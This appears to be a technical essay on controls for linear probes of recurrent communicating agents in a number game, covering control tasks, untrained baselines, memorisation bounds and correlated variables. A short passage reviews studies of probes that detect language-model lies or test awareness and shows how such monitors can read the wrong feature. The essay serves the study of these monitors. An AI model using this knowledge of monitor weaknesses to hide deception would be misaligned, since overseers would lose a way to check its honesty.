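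The counting argument depends on the partner's number staying the same and on each message depending only on that number. The exact result that Zhao and colleagues prove for deterministic worlds covers this case. The memory needs one unit for each possible state, and a nonlinear encoder has to turn each observation into log-probabilities before adding it. (If the world can leave some states for good, the encoder also needs a short window of recent observations.)

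Their second result allows the state to depart from its expected path with a small probability ε at each step. The memory then keeps a fading average of the evidence. For a number that usually stays the same, the update is

w_t = (1 − δ) w_{t−1} + δ log p(o_t | s)

with one entry of w for each possible state s. Here o_t is the new observation and δ sets how quickly old evidence fades. As ε approaches zero, so does the long-run rate at which the largest entry of w names the wrong state. With a suitable δ, the error shrinks in proportion to ε log(1/ε), as it does for the best nonlinear method. Zhao and colleagues' conditions are:

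- every observation must be possible in every state that the world keeps returning to;
- no two of these states may produce the same pattern of observations over time;
- δ must approach zero, but more slowly than ε.

In the number game, a noisy channel satisfies the first condition because random replacement can produce any symbol, whatever the number is. The second condition requires the partner to send different patterns of symbols for different numbers.

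Real senders also violate the assumption that each observation depends only on the current state. Wu and Xiao's agents have memories, so what they send can depend on what they have already sent and received. If an agent sends its number once and then stays silent to save reward, the later silences provide no new evidence, and a memory that added the same amount for each silence would drift towards a false belief. One could count the sender's memory as part of the hidden state, but channel errors change that memory at random, so the theorem for deterministic worlds would no longer apply.

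The fading average has the same form as the GRU update, with δ as the update gate and the log-probabilities as the candidate state. A GRU that starts from zero keeps each memory unit between −1 and 1, so it can hold a scaled-down average but not a total that grows without limit.

Zhao and colleagues also found a practical advantage to the fading average. They built a game in which an agent with a ready-made memory moves around a ring of twelve positions and receives noisy signals from beacons. Policies learned quickly from the fading average but slowly and unreliably from the raw running totals, because the totals drifted towards large negative numbers. Converting the running totals to probabilities first gave the best returns.

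### When agents can also see each other

In many tasks, an agent can also learn about its partner by watching it. Probe accuracy will then start at chance and climb even without messages. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, found this in Overcooked, a cooperative game in which two agents prepare and serve soup. They trained GRU agents with partners that worked at different speeds on each of two subtasks. The agents could tell a partner which subtask to do, but had to discover its speeds during the episode.

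At the start of an episode, linear probes for the partner's speeds did no better than probes trained on random data. Probe accuracy then rose as the agents worked together. It was highest in agents that had trained with many partners and could assign subtasks to them. In agents that couldn't assign subtasks, it was lower even than in agents that had trained with only one partner.

The agents with only one training partner had no reason to learn to tell partners apart, yet probe accuracy rose for them too. Some information about a partner evidently enters a recurrent memory whenever the partner's behaviour affects its input. Above-chance accuracy therefore doesn't show that training taught an agent to track its partner.

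If agents can both see each other and exchange messages, researchers need an extra test to show that a fact came through the messages. They can replace the messages, leave everything else the agent sees unchanged, and fit the probe again. Any remaining accuracy must come from another source. Researchers should keep the partner's visible behaviour the same in both conditions, for example by replaying a recording of it. Otherwise, replacing the messages could change how the partner acts, and therefore what the agent learns by watching.

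Blocking the agent's view is not a reliable substitute for this test. Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained "blind" agents that observed only their own square, position and orientation, and what they were holding. After training with varied partners, these agents delivered 9.43 soups per episode with new partners, compared with 5.8 for recurrent agents trained with a single partner and 1.08 for agents without memory. The blind agents apparently adapted to a partner they couldn't see, probably because the partner's competence affected their own work.

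An agent may even learn about others without any memory. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018), Matiisen, Labash and colleagues trained three agents to spread out over three landmarks. The agents were feedforward networks, so they carried no hidden state between steps, and they sent no messages. Each agent saw the positions of the landmarks and of the other agents. Matiisen and colleagues trained linear classifiers on each agent's internal activity to predict which landmark each of the other agents would occupy at the end of the episode.

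The first scores were misleadingly high because the agents had developed fixed preferences for particular landmarks during training. In successful episodes, one agent went to the same landmark 99% of the time, so a classifier could predict its choice almost perfectly by always selecting that landmark, without using the hidden activity. Matiisen and colleagues removed the preferences by shuffling the order of the agents in every training episode.

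After this change, accuracy from the first hidden layer was between 50% and 70%, compared with 33% for guessing. It was above chance at the first step and rose during the episode. Classifiers trained on the raw observations were less accurate. Since the hidden layer can't contain any information that the observations lack, the network had made the information easier to read. Accuracy was lower in the second hidden layer, which Matiisen and colleagues suggest is more involved in choosing the agent's own action.

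Part of the score may come from the agent's own plan. The reward encourages the agents to choose different landmarks, so if a classifier can tell where an agent is heading, it can rule out that landmark for the others. Guessing between the remaining two would then be right half the time. The independent numbers in Wu and Xiao's game remove this shortcut, because an agent's own number gives no information about its partner's.

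In both studies, agents adapted to the partners they trained with. Matiisen and colleagues paired each trained agent with two simple agents that always went to fixed landmarks. The agent with the 99% preference completed the task in 78% of episodes when its favourite landmark was free, but in only 5% and 2% when the free landmark was one of the other two. It had relied on its partners' habits, much as Wu and Xiao's receivers relied on their partners' codes.

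### When the message is itself a hidden state

In some language-model systems, agents pass internal activity to each other instead of text. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* (2026) examines four such agents working on mathematics, science and coding problems. A linear readout could identify the task and each agent's role almost perfectly. The hidden states also carried information about whether an answer was correct, but those of a single model working alone carried just as much. The study therefore attributes this information to the underlying language model rather than to the exchange between agents.

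A probe on a receiver needs to be compared with a probe on a receiver that got no message. In Wu and Xiao's game, the hidden state at step 0 can serve as this baseline. Language-model agents have no such natural baseline, because they share extensive training and often work on the same problem.

*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) instead compares three conditions: the receiving agent gets the right message, no message, or a message that the sender produced for a different example. The agents are diffusion language models, which produce an answer by repeatedly revising a masked text. A small trained module compresses the sender's internal state into four vectors and passes them to the receiver.

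| Task | No message | Right message | Message from another example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of facts split between agents | 8.6% | 72.9% | 9.3% |
| Requesting a code and receiving it | 9.8% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Science questions with one fact per agent | 72.6% | 80.8% | 46.8% |

On the science questions, the right message improved accuracy by only 8 points over silence, but a wrong message lowered it by 26 points. Testing only by silencing the channel would have made the receiver look much less responsive to messages than it was. When Gazzaev and colleagues changed one of the sender's facts in the task with the chain of facts, the receiver chose the answer that matched the new fact in 72.9% of cases.

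Wrong messages can also do more harm than silence in Wu and Xiao's game, because the receiver misreads a stranger's symbol even though it depends on the correct number. In Gazzaev and colleagues' experiment, the receiver can read the message, but the message is about a different question. Gazzaev and colleagues also trained their channel with supervision, while Wu and Xiao's agents developed their codes from reward alone.

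A language model may benefit from a message that it could have produced itself, so even a message with the right content may not give the receiver anything it lacked. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) separate the value of content specific to the current example from the extra value of having another agent supply it. They gave mathematics and science problems to Qwen3 language models that relay internal representations. Comparisons that replaced the message with an agent's own representation showed that the two values differ. In the number game, an agent can't produce its partner's number itself, so everything it learns about that number has to come from the partner.

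## Could the probe be doing the work?

A high probe score can mean that the agent's memory holds a fact in a simple, consistent form, or that the probe has memorized which hidden states go with which answers. A probe's capacity is the number of arbitrary labellings of the data it could fit by memorization. Wu and Xiao's probes scored 1.000 for an agent's own number and 0.999 for its partner's. Testing the same probes on meaningless labels would help show how much of those scores could come from memorization.

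### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They worked with ELMo, a language model that produces a vector for each word in a sentence, and trained probes to read the word's part of speech from the vector, choosing among 45 tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and kept it wherever the word appeared. Grammar is no help with such tags. A probe can only identify the word and remember its tag, and because the tag never changes, what it remembers from the training sentences also pays off on new ones. The measure they derive from this is

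selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe for parts of speech | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, weight matrix restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The hidden layer of 1,000 units raised the real score by 0.1 points and the control score by 21.6, so the small gain on the real task may come only from extra memorising. A linear probe memorises much less, but it still scored 71% on the meaningless control task.

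On a second task, where the probe must find the word that each word grammatically depends on, the probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on random rules (93.0%) than on real grammar (92.3%). Hewitt and Liang also tried the usual ways to limit an overly flexible probe. Smaller hidden layers and well-chosen penalties on large weights raised selectivity, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not reliably do so. For parts of speech, training on fewer sentences also helped, which suggests that the probe needed fewer examples to learn the real tags than the random ones.

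### How many histories there are to memorise

The two-agent game has so few possible inputs that we can count the hidden states a probe would have to memorise. A GRU with fixed weights always turns the same inputs into the same hidden state. For agents trained without the echo, the only inputs that vary at step 0 are the agent's own number and its context, so the hidden state can take at most 3 × 6 = 18 values. By step 1 the agent has also received one of seven symbols, which raises the maximum to 126, and by step 2 it is 882.

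A linear classifier that separates two labels in 128 dimensions has 129 adjustable numbers, namely 128 weights and an offset. It can therefore produce any desired scores at 129 points, as long as the points are in general position, meaning that no more of them share a line, a plane or a larger flat space than they have to. The same holds with three labels, since each label has its own weights. For more points, Cover's theorem gives the number of two-way labellings of N points that the classifier can reproduce:

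C(N) = 2 · Σ_{k=0}^{128} (N − 1 choose k)

There are 2^N labellings in total. At N = 258, twice the number of adjustable numbers, the classifier can reproduce exactly half of them.

| Step | Most hidden states possible | Two-way labellings that a linear probe could fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | all |
| 1 | 126 | all |
| 2 | 882 | practically none |

Memorising may still be possible from step 2 on, despite the last row, because 882 is only an upper limit. Agents don't use every symbol in every situation. If each agent always sends its most likely symbol over a clean channel, the two numbers and two contexts determine the whole episode. They allow 3 × 3 × 6 × 6 = 324 combinations, so an agent's hidden state can take at most 324 values at any step. A linear probe could fit about 0.01% of the two-way labellings of that many points. If the symbols depend only on the sender's number and the step,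 as they nearly do for Wu and Xiao's agents, only 3 × 6 × 3 = 54 values remain, and a linear probe could again fit any labelling.

Testing the probe on new episodes does not rule out memorisation. Wu and Xiao evaluated their agents on 10,000 episodes, in which each of the 324 combinations appears about 31 times on average. With a random split, nearly every test episode repeats a history from the training episodes, so a probe that had memorised those histories would get a near-perfect score.

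Even if the probe memorised its answers, the hidden state would still contain the information. A probe can only look up an answer if histories with different answers lead to different hidden states, so Fano's bound still holds. But memorising would undermine the idea that the agent stores its number in a form that one fixed readout could also find in a new situation. With 18 points in 128 dimensions, a single readout that works in all six contexts could exist for any labelling, so its existence is weak evidence that the agent stores its number in the same way in every context.

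Two things make memorising harder than the count suggests. One is that the points may not be in general position. If the memory starts at zero, the GRU equations reduce at step 0 to

h_0 = z_0 ⊙ tanh(W x_0)

and W x_0 is a sum of one vector for the number, one for the context and one for the step. If the gate and the tanh function had no bending effect, the 18 hidden states would all lie in a space of 2 + 5 = 7 dimensions, and a linear probe could be sure of fitting an arbitrary labelling of only 8 of them. The bending does push the points out of that space, but perhaps only slightly.

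The other is the L2 penalty, which adds a term to the training loss that grows with the sum of the squared weights. Wu and Xiao set it at 0.01 for these probes. A probe needs large weights to exploit slight bends in the hidden states, and the penalty discourages them. How strongly it does so depends on the scale of the hidden states. Too strong a penalty hides real information. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) tested probes on small sequence models and found that one very strong setting cut accuracy at one layer from 0.978 to 0.418.

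### Holding out configurations

A more direct test is to leave some combinations of number and context out of the probe's training data. With six contexts, one could leave out one number in each, training the probe on 12 combinations and testing it on the other 6. Every number and every context would still appear in training. A probe that has found a consistent code for the number will get the missing combinations right.

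A probe that relies on the context would do worse than chance on held-out combinations. If the number 2 is held out for context 4, that context occurs only with 0 and 1 in training. A probe that has learned which numbers go with context 4 will then predict 0 or 1 and be wrong every time it is tested on the held-out combination. For a probe of the partner's number, the held-out combinations should be of the agent's own number, its context and the partner's number.

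Wu and Xiao come close to such a test with the three contexts they kept out of the agents' training, where the partner probe also reached 1.000 by step 2. They don't say whether they reused the probe from the familiar contexts or fitted a new one. If they reused it, the result is strong evidence against memorising, because the new contexts produce hidden states it wasn't fitted on. Memorising would have been even easier for a new probe, because there were fewer histories to memorise. They also give no score for the agent's own number in these contexts.

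### Random labels and shuffled labels

Hewitt and Liang's control task, adapted to the number game, assigns a random label (0, 1 or 2) to each combination of own number and context, and uses the same labels in training and testing. From step 1 on, the combination should also include the symbols received. Fitting the same probe with the same penalty to these labels measures how much the probe can memorise from these hidden states, without assuming general position.

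The floor for the control score is 54%, rather than one third, because a probe that could read only the agent's own number would score that much on the control task. Each number occurs in six contexts with random labels, and the most common label covers 3.2 of the six on average. The score also varies with the draw of the labels, so it takes many draws to get a stable figure. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines probes for whether a language model registers that it is being tested, and measures the distance between a real score and its controls in units of the controls' spread.

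If the control score is near 100%, selectivity is near zero however well the agent stores its number, so low selectivity isn't evidence that the agent stores it poorly. It means the probe has to be tested on held-out combinations, because accuracy on familiar ones can't show whether the agent stores the number.

Jiang ran a control that looks similar but answers a different question. The models were four-layer networks of several kinds, including GRUs and LSTMs, that track a quantity as they read a sequence:

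- whether the number of ones so far is odd or even (Parity);
- how deeply the current bracket is nested (Dyck);
- how three objects stand after a series of rearrangements (S₃).

For the control, Jiang gave each sequence the complete series of labels from another sequence. This preserves how labels change over time and how common each label is at each position, so the appropriate baseline is the accuracy from always guessing the most common label at each position. Jiang used ten shuffles across three model seeds.

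| Task | Baseline from position alone | Control probes (range of means) | Real probes, best layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0.500 | 0.498–0.502 | 0.9997–1.000 |
| Dyck | 0.242 | 0.242–0.243 | 1.000 |
| S₃ | 0.177 | 0.175–0.179 | near 1.000, except 0.938 for the transformer |

The control probes stayed at the baseline, but a probe of any capacity would have done so. Jiang's test sequences do not appear in training, and their shuffled labels are unrelated to their content, so memorising the training data cannot help. In Hewitt and Liang's task, each word keeps its random tag, so a probe can raise its score by memorising the tags. Shuffling whole series is still useful because it shows how much accuracy comes from position alone, and a control score above the baseline would reveal an error, such as test sequences leaking into training. The equivalent control in the number game would swap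 the private numbers between episodes, and the probe should then score one third.

### What an untrained network remembers

A recurrent network can remember its inputs without any training. Reservoir computing, an established technique, relies on this: it leaves a random recurrent network unchanged and trains only a linear readout. Anyone who claims that training taught an agent to remember should therefore compare the agent with an untrained copy.

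A rough calculation suggests that a linear probe could do well on an untrained GRU in the number game. With small random weights, the GRU's update gate sits near 0.5, so about 0.2% of the first input is left after nine steps. But the network is close to linear, so its hidden state is roughly a weighted sum of everything the agent has received. At a given step, the agent's own number can move this sum in 2 independent directions, the context in 5, and each symbol in 6. After nine symbols, there are 2 + 5 + 54 = 61 directions in a memory with 128 dimensions. Random directions are almost always linearly independent when there are fewer of them than dimensions, so a linear probe could cancel the other inputs and read the agent's own number exactly, however faint it is.

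In practice, the network's slight nonlinearity would blur the trace, and the L2 penalty would discourage the large weights needed to read it. The untrained GRU's score would probably fall in later steps, but finding out when would require running the experiment. If it stayed at 1.000 to the end, the trained agent's memory would still be real, but the probe's results would not be evidence of what the agent learned.

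The untrained GRU should receive a recording of the trained agent's inputs, including the partner's symbols. It may then score well on the partner's number too, because the trained sender already encodes the number in its symbols and the receiver only has to retain them. In that case, the rise from 33.4% to 99.9% in two steps would reflect the sender's training much more than the receiver's.

Probes can also extract some information from untrained transformers, which are not recurrent. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) reset all the weights of the language model GPT-2 to random values. A linear probe on this model still identified the correct part of speech 38.8% of the time, compared with 89.6% on the trained model and 12.6% for always guessing the most common tag. Random weights evidently preserve enough information about which word is present for a probe to learn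 some of the tags itself.

### What the inputs give away

Comparison with a probe on the current input alone tests whether the hidden state adds anything to that input. Matiisen and colleagues made this comparison for feedforward agents, using classifiers on raw observations. In agents without the echo, the agent's own number is masked after step 0, and the input contains only the context, the step number and the partner's last symbol. An input probe for the agent's own number should therefore score about one third. In agents with the echo, it could score higher.

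The comparison with the input alone matters more for the partner's number. The hidden state at step 2 reflects a symbol that has just arrived, and if that symbol identifies the number, the probe would score perfectly even on an agent with no memory. In later steps the partner is often silent, and the current symbol then carries little information about the number. A high score from the hidden state at those steps, with a low score from the input alone, would show that the receiver remembers.

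An agent could also pass this test with a crude memory, such as a tally of the symbols received so far. Jiang checks for this in an experiment on sequences with two types of bracket. After a closing bracket, the probe has to predict the type of the innermost bracket still open, which was opened at least eight symbols earlier. A probe on the current symbol scored 0.496 and a probe on the position scored 0.499, no better than guessing, but a probe on the counts of each symbol so far scored 0.755. Jiang therefore built a test set in which the counts and the last four symbols are the same for both answers, so all these baselines score exactly 0.500.

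On this test set, the probe scored 0.961 at the third of four layers in transformers that had learned to name the open bracket. It scored 0.543 in transformers that had learned only how deeply the brackets were nested. The networks received the same sequences and the probes had the same capacity, so the difference must come from what the networks had learned. A similar control in the number game would be an agent that receives its partner's symbols but whose reward never depends on the partner's number.

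### Nonlinear probes and description length

A nonlinear probe tests whether a linear one has missed information. In Jiang's comparison, the nonlinear probe scored at most 0.75 percentage points higher at the layers where the tracked quantity became readable. It scored about 6 points higher at the first layer of one network on the nesting task, where the information was apparently present but not yet in linear form. A nonlinear probe could barely improve on Wu and Xiao's linear state probes, which already score at or near 100%, and it would be much better at memorising. Nonlinear probes become useful when a linear probe fails, because they can help distinguish a forgotten number from one stored in a more complicated form.

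When every score is near 100%, description length can help where accuracy can't in telling whether a probe has found a simple code or memorised the answers, because it also counts the bits needed to learn them. Noël lists it among the refinements that followed Hewitt and Liang's paper, and credits it to Voita and Titov (2020). In one version, the probe receives the examples in sequence and predicts each label before learning it. Each prediction adds −log₂ q bits to the total, where q is the probability the probe gave the correct label.

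Suppose a probe can only memorise. It has to guess the first time it meets each combination of number and context, which adds log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of loss, and it adds none when the combination returns. The total is 28.5 bits for 18 combinations and about 1,400 bits for 882 histories. A probe that recognises each number in any context after seeing it once has to guess at most three times, for a total of 4.8 bits, however many histories there are. Both probes end up with perfect accuracy. These figures are idealised, since a real linear probe needs more than one example to find the right direction, but the gap should remain and widen with the number of histories.

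### Does a control task measure only the probe?

Li and colleagues object that accuracy on a control task depends on the network as well as on the probe. They repeated Hewitt and Liang's control on GPT-2 with a linear probe, a probe with a hidden layer, and prompting. For prompting, they wrote the question as text, put a series of trained vectors in front of it, and had GPT-2 itself produce the answer.

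| Method | Trained GPT-2: real tags | Trained GPT-2: random tags | Random GPT-2: real tags | Random GPT-2: random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Hidden-layer probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |

Scores on random tags were lower on the random GPT-2 than on the trained one for all three methods, and for prompting they collapsed. If only the probe's capacity mattered, they would be about the same on both networks. The two kinds of control also rank the methods differently. Prompting is the worst method by selectivity on the trained model, with 19.8 points against 40.8 for the linear probe, but the best by its score on the random network, because it learned almost nothing there on its own.

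Hewitt and Liang recognised that the network also affects the control. They applied the same linear probe to two layers of ELMo and found slightly higher accuracy on the first (97.2% against 96.6%) but higher selectivity on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They attributed this to word identity being easier to read in the first layer, which makes random tags easier to memorise there. On this view, the control measures how well a particular probe can memorise from a particular set of vectors, which one needs to know before trusting that probe's score on those vectors.

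The objection does succeed against using selectivity to rank methods or networks. In the number game, random labels are hard to fit if an agent stores its number and context as a plain sum, and easy if it mixes the two thoroughly. Two agents could therefore both remember the number perfectly and still differ in selectivity. Prompting also doesn't fit the idea of a separate probe well, since the trained vectors pass through all of GPT-2 and can use its computations. An untrained network is flawed as a control in a different way, since a probe may do badly on it just because the network has scrambled its input. Because the two controls have different flaws, there is good reason to run both.

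### The controls behind the perfect scores

Wu and Xiao's design includes several controls, among them the mask, the agents trained without the echo, and the partner probe at step 0, which scored no better than chance. The step 0 result is not evidence about the probe's capacity, because each of the 18 possible hidden states at that step occurs with all three partner numbers. Even a probe that had memorized every hidden state could not beat chance on new episodes.

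Their specification of the state-probe tests does not include a control task, an untrained GRU, a probe on the input alone, a nonlinear probe or a description-length measurement. They do shuffle labels, but for a different probe that detects whether the channel replaced a message.

These gaps hardly matter to whether the agents know the two numbers, because they act correctly far too often to be guessing. The gaps do matter for two stronger claims that a perfect score might seem to support, that training created the memory and that each number takes the same form across contexts. The state-probe results provide no evidence about the first claim. The partner probe's success in new contexts supports the second, if the probe was not retrained for those contexts.

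### A score below the baseline

Another of Wu and Xiao's probes shows why a probe's accuracy should be compared with that of always giving the most common answer, rather than with 50%. They trained this probe to tell from h_t whether the noisy channel, which replaces a quarter of all messages, had replaced the one sent at step t. The GRU computes h_t before the replacement happens, so h_t can't contain the answer. The probe was right 70.0% of the time, which is better than a coin toss but worse than the 75% it would get by always answering "not replaced".

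Wu and Xiao make this comparison themselves and explain the shortfall by overfitting. With nothing real to find, they suggest, the probe fits accidental patterns in its training data and then wrongly reports some replacements. It is possible to check whether this would be enough. If the probe answers "replaced" in a share q of cases, regardless of the truth, its accuracy is

0.75 (1 − q) + 0.25 q = 0.75 − 0.5 q

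An accuracy of 0.700 therefore requires false patterns strong enough to make the probe answer "replaced" 10% of the time.

Overfitting can explain the score only if the probe had very little training data. Without any signal, the correct log-odds of a replacement are always log(0.25/0.75) = −1.10. If a logistic probe has 129 parameters and is trained on n examples without a regularization penalty, its estimated log-odds scatter around this value with a variance of about 129/(0.1875 n), where 0.1875 is 0.25 × 0.75. The probe predicts a replacement when its estimate is above zero, which happens 10% of the time if n is about 1,000. With 5,000 examples, half of the evaluation set, it would happen about 0.15% of the time, and accuracy would be 0.749. A penalty would reduce the scatter further.

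There is other evidence against overfitting. Overfitting should depend on the network, but the score varied by only 0.003 between seeds and was the same in agents trained without the echo. In agents without the echo, a separately trained probe for replacements in the previous message scored 0.76 at steps 2 to 5, about the same as the 0.75 baseline.

A simpler explanation is that the channel replaced 30% of messages in this test's data, so always predicting "not replaced" would score exactly 0.700. This idea can be checked against two more results. One step later, when the echo has arrived, a probe can detect every replacement except the one in seven where the random symbol equals the original. And a probe for the delivered symbol would do fairly well by predicting the agent's original symbol.

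| Strategy | Score at 25% replaced | Score at 30% replaced | Wu and Xiao's probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "not replaced" | 0.750 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Detect every visible replacement one step later | 0.964 | 0.957 | 0.958 (step 1) |
| Name the intended symbol as the delivered one | 0.786 | 0.743 | 0.747 |

All three results fit a rate of 30% better than the 25% that Wu and Xiao report. The higher rate is still a conjecture, but counting the labels in their test data would settle it. Their conclusion that the hidden state contains no sign of the replacement at the same step holds at either rate, because it follows from the order of events.

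Shuffled labels can also make a probe look better than it is. Wu and Xiao report them for only one probe, which they trained on random replacements and then tested on messages that the channel had replaced with silence. It scored 0.773. Always answering "not replaced" would score 0.75, and by that standard the probe detected almost nothing, as Wu and Xiao acknowledge. Against randomly permuted labels the same probe scored only 0.658, because it often answers "replaced" and those answers are mostly wrong once the labels are random.

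### An order for the controls

For a study of this kind, it makes sense to begin with the controls that need no new training of agents or probes:

1. Count the labels and the distinct histories in the test data at every step, and next to each score report the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always naming the most common label.
2. Divide the data by configuration, so that the probe is tested on combinations it has not met.
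3. Fit the same probe to the current input, and to a tally of all inputs so far.
4. Fit it to an untrained GRU that receives the recorded inputs of the trained agent.
5. Fit it to random labels for each configuration, with the same penalty and many draws.
6. Try a nonlinear probe if the linear one fails, and measure description length if every score is close to 100%.

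## What the decoded label stands for

A probe can pass all of these controls and still decode something other than the variable in its label. Fitting only makes the probe predict the label, so if two variables are correlated in the training episodes, the probe may rely on either of them or on a mixture.

In the two-agent number game, several variables go together with an agent's own number:

| What the probe might be reading | Why it predicts the agent's own number | Cases that would tell them apart |
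|---|---|---|
| The correct self-action | It fixes the number once context and step are known | Episodes with different contexts |
| The symbol the agent is about to send | The agent chooses it according to its number | Steps at which two numbers lead to the same symbol |
| The number the agent saw at step 0 | It never changes in the basic game | Episodes in which the number changes |

The correct self-action at a given step depends on both the number and the context. Dividing the six contexts by 3 leaves the remainders 0, 1 and 2 equally often, so across all contexts the correct action is unrelated to the number, and a probe that decoded the action instead of the number would score one third. If all episodes had the same context, each number would have its own correct self-action, and nobody could tell which of the two a probe was decoding.

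In the contexts that Wu and Xiao kept out of training, the agents' actions about their partners were right only 32.9% of the time, no better than guessing, yet a probe could still read the partner's number perfectly by step 2. The probe can't have been reading the correct action, because the network was failing to compute it.

### Why probes pick up correlated variables

A probe can rely on a correlated variable even when the right one is enough for a perfect score. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* for classifiers that maximise the margin, which is the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. Logistic regression without a penalty tends towards the same solution on separable data.

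Suppose a network has two units, the first carrying the variable we want and the second a correlated one. The training data contain four hidden states:

- (1, 1) and (3, −1), labelled "yes";
- (−1, −1) and (−3, 1), labelled "no".

The sign of the first unit matches the label in every example, and a probe that reads only this unit has a margin of 1. A probe that adds the two units also classifies every example correctly, with a margin of √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore selects the sum, even though the second unit has the wrong sign in half of the examples. The second unit only has to agree with the label in the examples closest to the boundary. On a new hidden state such as (1, −1.5), the sum is negative and the probe outputs "no", although the first unit indicates "yes".

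Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how accurately a probe can detect an object from correlated features alone. They trained probes on an image-recognition network to detect 148 kinds of object, such as horses. For each object, they then trained a second probe, using as positive examples only pictures that the first probe had wrongly classified as containing the object. None of the second probes' training pictures contained the object, but these probes detected it with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the first probes and 50% for guessing.

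The choice of examples also affects which direction in the hidden state a probe finds. Noël contrasted prompts that announce a test with prompts that don't, to build directions for whether a language model registers that it is being tested. Two directions built from the same wording on different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical. Directions built from different wordings had a similarity of 0.37. In the number game, the environment defines the label, so there is no wording to choose. One can still fit the probe on different contexts or steps and check whether the directions agree.

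### Choosing cases where the candidates disagree

The remedy is to test the probe on cases where the candidate variables differ. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* for eight probes meant to detect whether a language model's answer is true. They suspected that some probes instead detect whether the answer follows instructions, since the two usually go together. In their test, they ask the model for a sum and tell it to put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones.

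The score is the probability that a probe ranks a true answer above a false one, so 0.5 is chance. Seven of the eight methods scored between 0.03 and 0.39, including one that von Klinski and colleagues tested in two versions. These probes usually ranked the false answer that followed the instruction above the true one. The remaining probe scored 0.956, but it ranked false answers above true ones on other tests. A new probe, trained partly on questions that the model had been told to answer wrongly, scored 1.000.

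Passing such tests rules out only the candidates someone has thought of. On another model, Gemma 4, one of the older probes passed the test for instructions and two similar tests almost perfectly. It then scored 0.171 on true and false answers from a model playing a character with false beliefs, so it must have been relying on something else.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) uses a simpler check, scoring each probe on the labels of every other variable. In the number game, a probe for the agent's own number should score one third on the partner's numbers, since the two numbers are independent. The same check would be useful for the correct self-action, the context and the next symbol.

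Wu and Xiao used the same principle to study what agents send. In the version of the game where a number can change, they replaced the symbol the sender had just chosen with a different one. The sender's next symbol could then be the one it had chosen for the old number, the replacement that came back as an echo, or the one it would normally choose for the new number. These often coincide, so Wu and Xiao looked only at the 21.7% of cases in which all three were different and none was silence. In those cases, the sender gave the symbol for the new number a probability of 0.9992. The old number no longer mattered to the sender's messages, but a probe of the sender's hidden state might still find a trace of the old number.

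### Intended and transmitted symbols

The echo experiments raise the same problem for messages. The agent chooses an intended symbol, but the noisy channel may replace it, so the symbol others receive (the transmitted symbol) can differ. Wu and Xiao's probe for the intended symbol scored 1.000, and their probe for the transmitted symbol scored 0.747. They conclude that the hidden state encodes the symbol the agent meant to send, and that the agent compares this symbol with the echo.

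The main text describes both labels as symbols of the current step. If so, the scores follow from the order of events. A linear head on h_t produces the agent's message, so a linear probe for the intended symbol only has to copy that head's weights. A perfect score means that the agents choose their symbols almost without randomness, because a probe on h_t could not predict a random draw made after it.

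Since h_t contains no information about a replacement at the same step, a probe for the transmitted symbol can do no better than predict the intended one. This strategy would score 0.786 at the reported replacement rate of 25%, or 0.743 at the 30% that fits the other probes' scores better. The gap between 1.000 and 0.747 would therefore appear in any agent that sends symbols through a noisy channel, whether or not it ever received an echo.

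In their appendix, Wu and Xiao describe the same probe differently, as predicting the symbol transmitted at the previous step. By then the echo has delivered that symbol to the agent, so the probe could score near 1 if the network had retained it. A score of 0.747 would mean the network had partly lost the symbol it had just received.

Another result in the appendix fits this second description. Wu and Xiao counted a message as replaced whenever the probe's output differed from the intended symbol, and this method was correct 89.6% of the time. A probe that always output the intended symbol would never detect a replacement and would be correct only 75% of the time, so the probe in that analysis must have been decoding some information from the echo. The labels in Wu and Xiao's public code should show which timing produced the 0.747.

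With either timing, the perfect score for the intended symbol doesn't require the agent to store an intention separately. The hidden state contains the agent's own number at every step. If the agent's symbol depends only on its number and the step, anyone who can read the number can also work out the last symbol. Finding a separately stored intention would require cases where the same number and step led to different symbols.

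Another experiment seems to support the view that the sender compares the echo with the symbol it intended to send. In one condition, Wu and Xiao forced a different symbol onto the channel, which changed both what the partner received and what the echo carried. In another, they let the intended symbol through and changed only the echo. Both conditions raised the sender's probability of speaking at the next step by 0.141. Wu and Xiao argue that a sender comparing the echo with the transmitted symbol would respond only in the second condition.

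But the two conditions look the same to the sender at that step. In both, it receives an echo that differs from its intended symbol and a message that the partner sent before the change could affect it. The design therefore makes the responses equal. The conclusion is still right, because the echo is the sender's only record of the transmitted symbol.

### Replacements that agents without an echo seem to detect

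In agents with the echo, Wu and Xiao's probe for replacements in the previous message worked from step 2 on. In agents trained without the echo, it stayed near the 0.75 baseline through step 5, where it scored 0.77, then rose to 0.91 at step 6 and 0.96 at step 9. By then it did as well as in agents with the echo, where it scored 0.95.

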